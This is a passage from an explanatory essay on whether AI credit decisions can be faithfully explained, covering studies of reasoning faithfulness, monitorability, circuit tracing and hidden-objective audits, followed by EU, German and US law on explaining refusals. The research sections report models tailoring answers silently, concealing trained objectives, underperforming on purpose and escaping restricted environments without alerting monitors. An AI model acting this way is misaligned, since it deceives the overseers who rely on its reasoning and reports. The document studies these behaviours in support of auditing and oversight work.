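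Their standard was stricter than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If C is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share of answers that follow it silently is

C × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the preference appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers are tailored to it without any mention of it.

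All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a file than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first gap varied widely, with V 0.08 lower for files in GLM 5.2 and 0.77 lower in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in silent tailoring by at most 0.07. The researchers scripted the step that fetched the file, so they didn't test which files a model would open on its own. But the result is a serious concern for the lender's system, because loan officers' emails and notes are the kind of material a model would draw on without being told to.

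### Deleting steps from the reasoning

Another approach tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and measured how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and measured how often it produced the same answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so it is highest when every sentence matters and no single sentence is enough.

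One study tested 16 models on up to six tasks and sorted the results into three kinds. In genuine reasoning, the steps matter. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7% on school mathematics problems. In scaffolding, writing out steps helps, but no particular step is needed. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the same problems rose by 94 percentage points when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. In decoration, writing out steps doesn't help, and no particular step is needed. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a step changed its verdict 0.1% of the time.

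"Decoration" is too strong a word. One review described a film as "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that all pointed to a negative verdict. Deleting one leaves the others in place, so the answer would stay the same even if every step had contributed to it. A lender faces the same problem when it retrains a credit model without one of two inputs that carry the same information. Basu and Chakraborty's own results support this reading. When they wrote reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% in three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative. Low necessity can therefore mean that the steps are redundant with one another, though high necessity is still good evidence that the answer depends on them.

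### Why the tests disagree

These tests gave very different results for GPT-OSS-120B. Its reasoning acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time in Young's study, the second-best result of the 12 models. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, deleting a step changed its answer 0.3% of the time on film reviews and 10.9% on mathematics. The results are compatible because Young measured whether the reasoning discloses a particular influence, while Basu and Chakraborty measured whether the answer depends on particular sentences. If the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion in three places, deleting one mention may not change the answer. An answer can also depend on every step of the reasoning even though the reasoning omits why the model started in that direction. Basu and Chakraborty found that models with high scores on their test were more likely to give way to a user's suggestion.

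Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify which earlier steps each reasoning step logically needs, then measure how much the model's predictions rely on other steps instead. By this measure, unfaithful reasoning was associated with less certain predictions, but only weakly and inconsistently with wrong answers. A lender therefore can't show that its model's reasons are faithful by showing that the model's recommendations are accurate.

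The hint test comes closest to answering the refused applicant's question. A regulator can run a version of it by changing the neighbourhood in her file, submitting the file again and comparing the two sets of reasoning. Each version needs several runs, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the recommendation regularly changes with the neighbourhood but the reasoning mentions only debts, the stated reasons are incomplete, and the regulator has found the excluded ground without relying on them. If the recommendation doesn't change, that is good evidence that this model doesn't use the neighbourhood in this case, but it doesn't show whether the debts were the real reason.

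### Reasoning that is incomplete but still useful

Overseers can sometimes use a model's stated reasoning even when it is not fully faithful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor, often another language model, reads this evidence and raises an alarm or blocks an action. If an agent's reasoning includes a plan to delete the lender's records, the monitor can catch the plan even if the text omits much of what led the agent to it.

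*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Leading models scored well on both. But reasoning could pass both tests and still be unfaithful, because a complete and sensible argument for refusing a loan may not be the one that produced the refusal. Emmons and colleagues say that developers also need to test models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

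In *Monitoring monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers tested how well a monitor could identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it would cause harm. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. These results fit the view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended monitoring in addition to other safety methods and warned that changes in how companies build models could weaken it.

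Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things. By November, OpenAI researchers expected models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two reasons. Better models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write.

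In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in the AI Security Institute's own tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models could solve much harder mathematics problems without written working. They were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty sustaining this over very long reasoning. In simulated tests, they more often escaped a restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

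Companies may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method avoids training against a monitor, which could teach the model to write whatever the monitor accepts.

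Monitoring a model's written reasoning is better suited to catching an agent's misconduct than to checking the applicant's complaint. Breaking into a database takes several steps, and a monitor can find the plan if the model writes it down. A prejudice about a neighbourhood can shift a recommendation without any planning, so the reasoning could easily contain no trace of it. In the study by Gema and colleagues, monitors were generally worse at detecting that a model had decided to please the user in conditions where models more often did so without mentioning it in their reasoning.

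### Tracing one answer through the network

Lindsey and colleagues found the two calculations behind 36 + 59 by circuit tracing, which maps how a network gets from one prompt to one answer. Most units in a network don't stand for anything recognisable, so researchers first train transcoders, which replace parts of the network and imitate their outputs using units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often say what a feature responds to, such as the state of Texas or a late payment.

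A list of active features shows what information the network represents. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it doesn't show how the network combines that information to produce its behaviour. To find out, researchers build a graph:

1. They run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
2. They freeze the nonlinear steps at the values they took for this prompt. These include the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others. What remains is a set of weighted sums.
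3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the possible next words. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source s to a target t as aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active the source is and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection.
4. They remove negligible connections, and experts interpret the rest.

Suppose that in the lender's model, a feature for late payments has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature for high risk. The late-payments feature then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the high-risk feature. An overseer could read the calculation for this one prompt almost as she would read the original regression.

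The graph describes the substitutes, which may not work the same way as the network. Because researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graph also doesn't show why the model drew on the late payment and ignored the applicant's explanation next to it. Researchers can check a graph by suppressing a feature in the original network and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. People also have to sort and label the features, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate part of this work.

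Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is useful to scientists, who can choose which prompts to study, but too low for a regulator who wants an account of every refusal. The regulator also has no reason to expect the disputed cases to be among those the graphs can explain.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

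More than one circuit may fit perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

People can calculate XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. To find out which method the network used, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with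 one another.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a proposed method and looking for places in the network that carried it out. A place counted only if changing its values had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the method. They tried just two methods and found both in the same network, in 159 places altogether. So the stricter test, which intervenes in the network, didn't narrow the explanations down to one either.

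The number of explanations grew quickly with network size but fell when one network had to learn several tasks. Large language models learn a great many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per behaviour than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks are very different from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related problem in bigger networks, where replacing the examples with equivalent ones or paraphrasing the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit.

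If one circuit that reproduces the refusal uses the applicant's neighbourhood and another doesn't, the regulator can't treat either as the true explanation. But she may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that, for some purposes, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or let people control it. The regulator could suppress every feature she finds that responds to neighbourhoods and check whether the network still refuses the application. This would be particularly useful where the application doesn't state an excluded fact, such as ethnic origin, but the network infers it from names and addresses. If the network still refuses, she can't be sure that the neighbourhood had no effect, because the network may carry the same information in features she missed.

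Researchers can also use a model's internal states to check its written reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate these states into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and track the changes as the model writes. They then train a simple classifier on examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. On Qwen3, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. A language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.575. Internal states therefore contain evidence that the text lacks, but the classifier is wrong in about one case in four, which is too often to settle a dispute about a single refusal.

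### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can also look for an objective that affects many answers, rather than explain a single answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people can do this. Companies often train a language model to get higher scores from a reward model, a second network that rates its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also began to exploit flaws described only in the documents, so it had apparently acquired a general objective of producing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

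Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might get the model to reveal its objective, and examined its internals with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features people can often name.

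The experiment is encouraging evidence that auditors with enough access can find an objective that a model conceals. It also suggests that an ordinary customer's access isn't enough, though only one team was limited to that. It provides less evidence about how useful it is to look inside the network, because the teams that could do so also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model exploited.

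Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model with different tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

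With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as an assistant's reply. Tools that examined the network's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tool. In one case, features related to AI regulation led the agent to discover a bias against regulating AI in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. More often, the agent failed to guess correctly from such clues, or followed false leads.

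Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in ordinary replies, and the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the fourth team's failure in the earlier experiment. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In December 2025, AISI described another auditing game, which tested ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify those models either.

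At these success rates, an audit that finds nothing is only limited evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

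An audit that finds a hidden objective doesn't by itself show that the objective affected a particular output. A model that adds chocolate to recipes to get a higher score from a reward model will put it in a chocolate cake, but so would any other model. The recipe fits both a good purpose and a bad one. Chocolate in a vegetable soup would be much stronger evidence. In less obvious cases, the auditor can change the fact that triggers the behaviour and see whether the output changes. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. If it consistently praises an essay when the prompt mentions that the author works there, and criticises the same essay when the auditor removes that line, the employer's name affected the feedback. A prompt may contain thousands of facts, and the audit helps the auditor judge a single output mainly by identifying which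 of them to change.

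## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

An auditor can change facts in an application and rerun the model, but a refused applicant usually learns only what the law requires the lender to tell her. The law could require the lender to explain how the model turns people's data into scores, give the reasons for her own refusal (such as one late payment), or justify the refusal. European and American laws require different combinations of the first two, but they seldom require anyone to justify a refusal to the person refused.

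### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

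These rights are hard to use when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in court papers after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lender had made the decision.

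The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which interpreted Article 22 for the first time (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the lender would have had a duty to provide information it lacked, while SCHUFA, which held that information, would have had no duty to provide it. Article 22's obligations therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

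That ruling left open what a proper explanation contains, and how a refused person could prove that the lender had relied on the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

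The judgment was final, but the agency provided nothing further. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that this information was true.

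The CJEU required less than the expert in some respects and more in others. CK has a right to a plain-language explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, and the agency can't refuse on the grounds that its calculations are complex. She has no right to the formula itself, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. If the rating the agency reported to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, it has to explain how it arrived at the latter.

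The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. A lender can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its network, and a printout of the weights wouldn't count as an explanation.

It is less clear what such a lender could say instead. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can produce a counterfactual of this kind for any model by running it with different data. But "without the late payment, we would have approved the loan" describes how the output responds to one fact, and the lender may have had several such statements to choose from. It is doubtful that one of them describes a procedure, let alone principles. The CJEU said only that a national court *could* accept this kind of information for profiling like CK's, so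 one counterfactual may not always be enough.

The standard covers both mechanism and reasons, because the explanation must describe how the general procedure was applied to one person's data. It doesn't require a justification. An agency that marked people down for their address could comply with Article 15(1)(h) by saying so clearly, although the practice might well break other laws.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

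Austrian law had normally denied people access to their data if granting it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't fix the result in advance like this, because EU law requires each case to be decided individually. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would include the list of scores that the expert wanted.

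This gives an authority or court a chance to check whether an explanation is faithful when the person concerned can't. It works well for the kind of scoring formula the expert had in mind, but less well for a deep network, because a judge can't interpret the weights either. She would need someone to run the model on altered applications, which the judgment neither requires nor prevents.

### What the SCHUFA claimants won and lost

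Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied these rulings on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. To estimate how likely someone is to meet an obligation, the agency matches them with groups who had similar data in the past. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), it sorts the data into types, such as past defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history.

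*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter that one claimant received from SCHUFA in October 2023, with a table of all the scores it had sent out about him over the previous year. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating for each type of data, from "++" to "–". For enquiries from the same bank, the probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter contained no explanation for the difference. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how meaningful the score was.

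The claimants formally lost, because the BGH set aside the Dresden judgments so far as they went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing. The claimants have to reword their requests because the court considered two parts of the order too vague to enforce: which criteria influence a score "most strongly" and what the score's "meaningfulness" is. It also held that people have a right to this explanation only if someone relied heavily on the score in deciding about a contract with them. SCHUFA says it calculates one figure, the base score, only for people's own information and never sends it to anyone else. If the Dresden court finds this is true, SCHUFA won't have to explain that figure.

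In return, the BGH made it much easier to prove that a score mattered. A claimant must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. The presumption doesn't cover whether the score was right. Six appeal courts had demanded more. For example, the OLG Nürnberg (2025) placed the whole burden of proof on the person scored, reasoning that a credit agency can't see into its customers' decisions either. The BGH answered that the right would be worthless if the person had to prove what happened inside a bank.

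The BGH found that a table of ratings isn't enough where a score was decisive. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weights the types of data against one another, and obvious puzzles such as the jump from 2.13% to 22.43%. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret. This goes considerably further than earlier practice. Blasek (2025) noted that people could learn roughly how the scoring worked, for instance that it used logistic regression, but not which facts were used and how much weight each had.

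Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now look inside the scoring process only after it has harmed them. Someone who wants to check her score before applying for a flat has to wait until the landlord turns her down. In Hubrig's view, this reduces the right of access from a way to control how others use one's data to a way to limit damage afterwards. The objection is fair for individuals, but data protection authorities can act before anyone is harmed, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work.

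The BGH held that the GDPR's right of access does not cover information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. For purpose compliance, this is the claimants' most serious loss. A man whose score gives him a 22% chance of meeting his obligations can ask how SCHUFA weighted his credit history, but the GDPR doesn't entitle him to know how often the model is right about people like him. He would need to know this to judge whether the score was a good reason to refuse him.

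Outside experts or a regulator may also check a scoring method. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act required agencies to use a scientifically recognised statistical method and data that were relevant to the prediction. According to Blasek, the credit agency SCHUFA had outside experts review its method and disclosed it to the supervisory authority. A new section 37a replaced that rule on 20 November 2026. In the DSK's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities treat the new section as an exception to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions (Article 22), not as a general permission to process data, so an agency that relies on it still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. The authorities also expect companies that rely on their own legitimate interests to take the restrictions listed in section 37a into account,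 even if a human makes the final decision.

### Two European duties that fall on the user of the score

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires lenders to explain any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, if the consumer asks. A lender can't avoid this duty, set out in Article 18(8), by having an employee approve the model's recommendations. The consumer can demand human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision. Human intervention also lets her put her own view to the lender and ask it to review both the assessment and the loan decision.

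The duty to explain the assessment's effect on the decision could help the applicant whom the lender refused at 28%. A lender that says only "our model rated you too risky" describes the assessment but not its effect. To explain the effect, it would arguably have to tell her that it refuses everyone above 20%.

The Directive also comes closer than the GDPR to stating a purpose for judging the assessment. Article 18 requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. They must use relevant and accurate information about her financial circumstances. The article excludes sensitive categories of data, such as health and ethnic origin, and doesn't accept social networks as an outside source of information. An applicant who discovers that her score depended on such data can therefore object that the assessment broke the Directive's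 rules. She can't use those rules to demand a loan, because a lender may still turn down somebody who is likely to repay.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader, since it covers most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

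The system's role is only part of the mechanism. An employer could say that software ranked the candidates and a manager interviewed the top ten, without saying how the software ranked them. "The main elements of the decision" sounds more like the reasons for the decision in a particular case, and how much the article adds will depend on how courts read that phrase. An employer that bought its software may also know little about how it ranks candidates. The Act requires the provider to supply instructions that include, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output, but that doesn't guarantee a usable explanation of each ranking.

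Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so borrowers will often have to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. It won't help them until credit scoring counts as high-risk under the Act. That was due to happen in August 2026 but was postponed this year to December 2027, as IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports. Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their models for bias before then because retraining takes months.

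### Specific reasons under American law

For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

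Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones and must accurately describe factors it actually considered. The commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If its scoring system relied on the age of the applicant's car, it must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

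It also lets lenders choose how to find the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's result on each factor with the average for all applicants. Another compares it with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the lender uses the original regression. The average applicant spends 30% of income on debts and has 0.2 late payments and six years of history. Those who barely pass average 40%, 0.1 late payments and one year. Each number below shows how much a factor raised the refused applicant's sum z compared with that group:

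| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debts (45% of income) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Late payments (one) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| History (two years) | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The first method ranks her short history as the main reason for the refusal, while the second ranks the late payment first and doesn't count her short history as a reason at all. Both answers are arithmetically correct, so the main reason is ambiguous even in a model that anyone can read. The same problem arises when SHAP is used to explain a neural network, because its results depend on the baseline.

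In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use algorithms they don't understand. It warned that software that approximates a model after the fact may not be enough, because the lender must still be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. In a September 2023 circular, the bureau said that lenders couldn't pick the nearest reason from its sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

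The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its published interpretation of the law but left the law unchanged. The Act still requires specific reasons, Regulation B still requires that they be the reasons the lender acted on, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. Lenders now have less guidance on how specific their letters must be, but they would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to send vague ones.

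Regulation B contains one test that resembles a justification. If a lender wants its scoring system to take applicants' age into account, the system has to be "demonstrably and statistically sound". Among other things, the lender must develop the system to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to its own legitimate business interests, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Like the European directive, this test checks whether a rule serves a purpose, but the purpose is the lender's business instead of the borrower's protection. The applicant doesn't receive the evidence of the system's soundness with her refusal letter.

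Colorado is extending duties to explain beyond lending. Its SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. After an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person affected can ask the company to correct false data and have a human reconsider the decision. As with Article 86, a company could describe the technology's part accurately without saying much about why the technology favoured someone else.

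### Explanations that comply but don't help

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes a solely automated decision, including an agency whose score is decisive | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | An account of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision |
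| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that used a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | The American lender | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The company that used the technology | The decision and the technology's part in it |

A lender could comply with most of these rules and still give the applicant an explanation she can't use, which is what Górski means by a "regulatory fiction". For example, "length of credit history" is a specific and accurate reason. But if she has had an account for two years, she can't dispute it, and she can't learn from the letter how much history would be enough. A European lender might add that figure, but it wouldn't have to justify it.

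In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons for it. On this reading, even an accurate explanation doesn't comply if it gives the person nothing to contest. The BGH followed the same approach when it insisted that SCHUFA explain its widely varying scores. A person who sees an unexplained jump can't tell whether it comes from an error in the data, a different scoring model or a real change in the agency's estimate.

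This reply works when the dispute is about facts. If she is told that a late payment decided the matter but she never paid late, she can prove it and demand a new decision. The reply is weaker when the facts are right but the model is poor. She may contest the decision, but she would need evidence of how sound the model is, and the BGH has ruled out using the GDPR to get it. She would need help from a regulator or a court willing to order tests.

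The right is also slow to enforce. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court decided that CK was entitled to an explanation, and her case still had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. The review under the Consumer Credit Directive should be quicker, since the applicant can request it directly from the lender. But Article 18(8) doesn't set a standard for that review, so a lender could look at the same score again and reach the same decision.

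## How an overseer should treat a failure to justify

Suppose the applicant demands a justification for being refused, and the lender can't give one that stands up to questioning. She may think this proves the decision was wrong, while the lender may reply that it proves only that neural networks are complicated. Either could be right, depending on why the justification failed and how often justifications for sound decisions fail in the same way.

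### Four kinds of failed justification

Sometimes nobody can explain a decision. The lender's engineers have the network's weights and have honestly tried, but they can't work out why the applicant scored 0.28. Their failure is weak evidence against the refusal, because they would have been just as unable to explain a sound one. They can still describe the system's design and error rates, and Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that such information can do much of what people traditionally expect explanations to do. She also warns that an unreadable model makes it harder to tell whether the decision criteria suit unusual cases. The overseer should therefore test the model on altered versions of the application and have a person judge the applicant on evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as her bank statements.

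In other cases the lender gives an explanation that nobody has been able to verify, such as four reasons from SHAP or a paragraph from a language model. The overseer should treat it as a claim that the lender still has to prove. If the letter gives the late payment as a reason, she can ask the lender to remove it from the file and run the model again. Whether the explanation passes or fails, this test is more useful than the letter alone.

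A faithful explanation can also reveal a reason outside the declared purpose. If tests show that the applicant's neighbourhood pushed her over the threshold, and the lender had promised not to count it, that is direct evidence of non-compliance. The lender should get a chance to explain, since designers sometimes include a sensitive fact to even out a model's errors between groups. If it has no good explanation, it should decide again without the neighbourhood and look for other people affected in the same way.

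Finally, the lender may be able to explain its decision but refuse to. A lender with a good justification usually gains by giving it, so a refusal suggests that the lender doesn't have one. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse when the lender can show the information to a court or regulator in confidence. If it still refuses, the overseer can reasonably presume that the information would have damaged the lender's case.

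A lender that doesn't want to justify a decision has a motive to say it can't. The overseer can check by asking what the lender's engineers use to find faults in the model. If they use tests and explanation software, the lender can hand over the results.

| What happened | What it shows about the decision | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the output | Little | Test the model, and have a person decide on other evidence |
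| Nobody can verify the explanation | Little until someone tests it | Make the lender prove it or allow tests |
| A faithful explanation reveals an excluded reason | Strong evidence of non-compliance | Decide again without that reason, and check similar cases |
| The lender refuses to explain | Depends on what it had to gain by explaining | Presume against the lender until it proves otherwise |

### What a failure proves

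The strength of the evidence depends on how often justifications fail for compliant and for non-compliant outputs. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 (5%) are non-compliant. When the overseer asks for justifications, the lender fails to give an adequate one for 300 (60%) of the non-compliant decisions.

Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 decisions are non-compliant, and the lender fails to justify 300 of those 500. If it also fails to justify 30% of the 9,500 compliant decisions, that adds 2,850 failures. Only 300 of the 3,150 failures then come from non-compliant decisions, so a failure raises the probability that a decision is non-compliant from 5% to about 9.5%. If the lender fails to justify only 5% of the compliant decisions, that adds 475 failures. Then 300 of the 775 failures come from non-compliant decisions, and the probability rises to about 39%.

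Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | non-compliant) / P(failure | compliant)

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.3 = 2 in one case and by 0.6/0.05 = 12 in the other.

If nobody can ever justify any of a network's outputs, both failure rates are 100%, and the ratio is 1. The overseer then learns nothing about the applicant's refusal from the lack of a justification, so the probability stays at 5%. She does learn that this way of catching bad decisions doesn't work on the network. A failure to justify a decision is most informative when people can usually justify the system's decisions.

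The starting figure of 5% could be too low if people who complain have better grounds than those who don't. If 20% of disputed decisions were non-compliant, the same two failures would raise the probability to 33% and 75%.

An overseer won't know these rates in advance, but she can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily. She can select decisions that auditors have independently found to be sound, mix them with others, and ask the lender to justify them all. The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound decisions that the lender can't justify. The rate for non-compliant decisions is harder to measure because she has to find some first.

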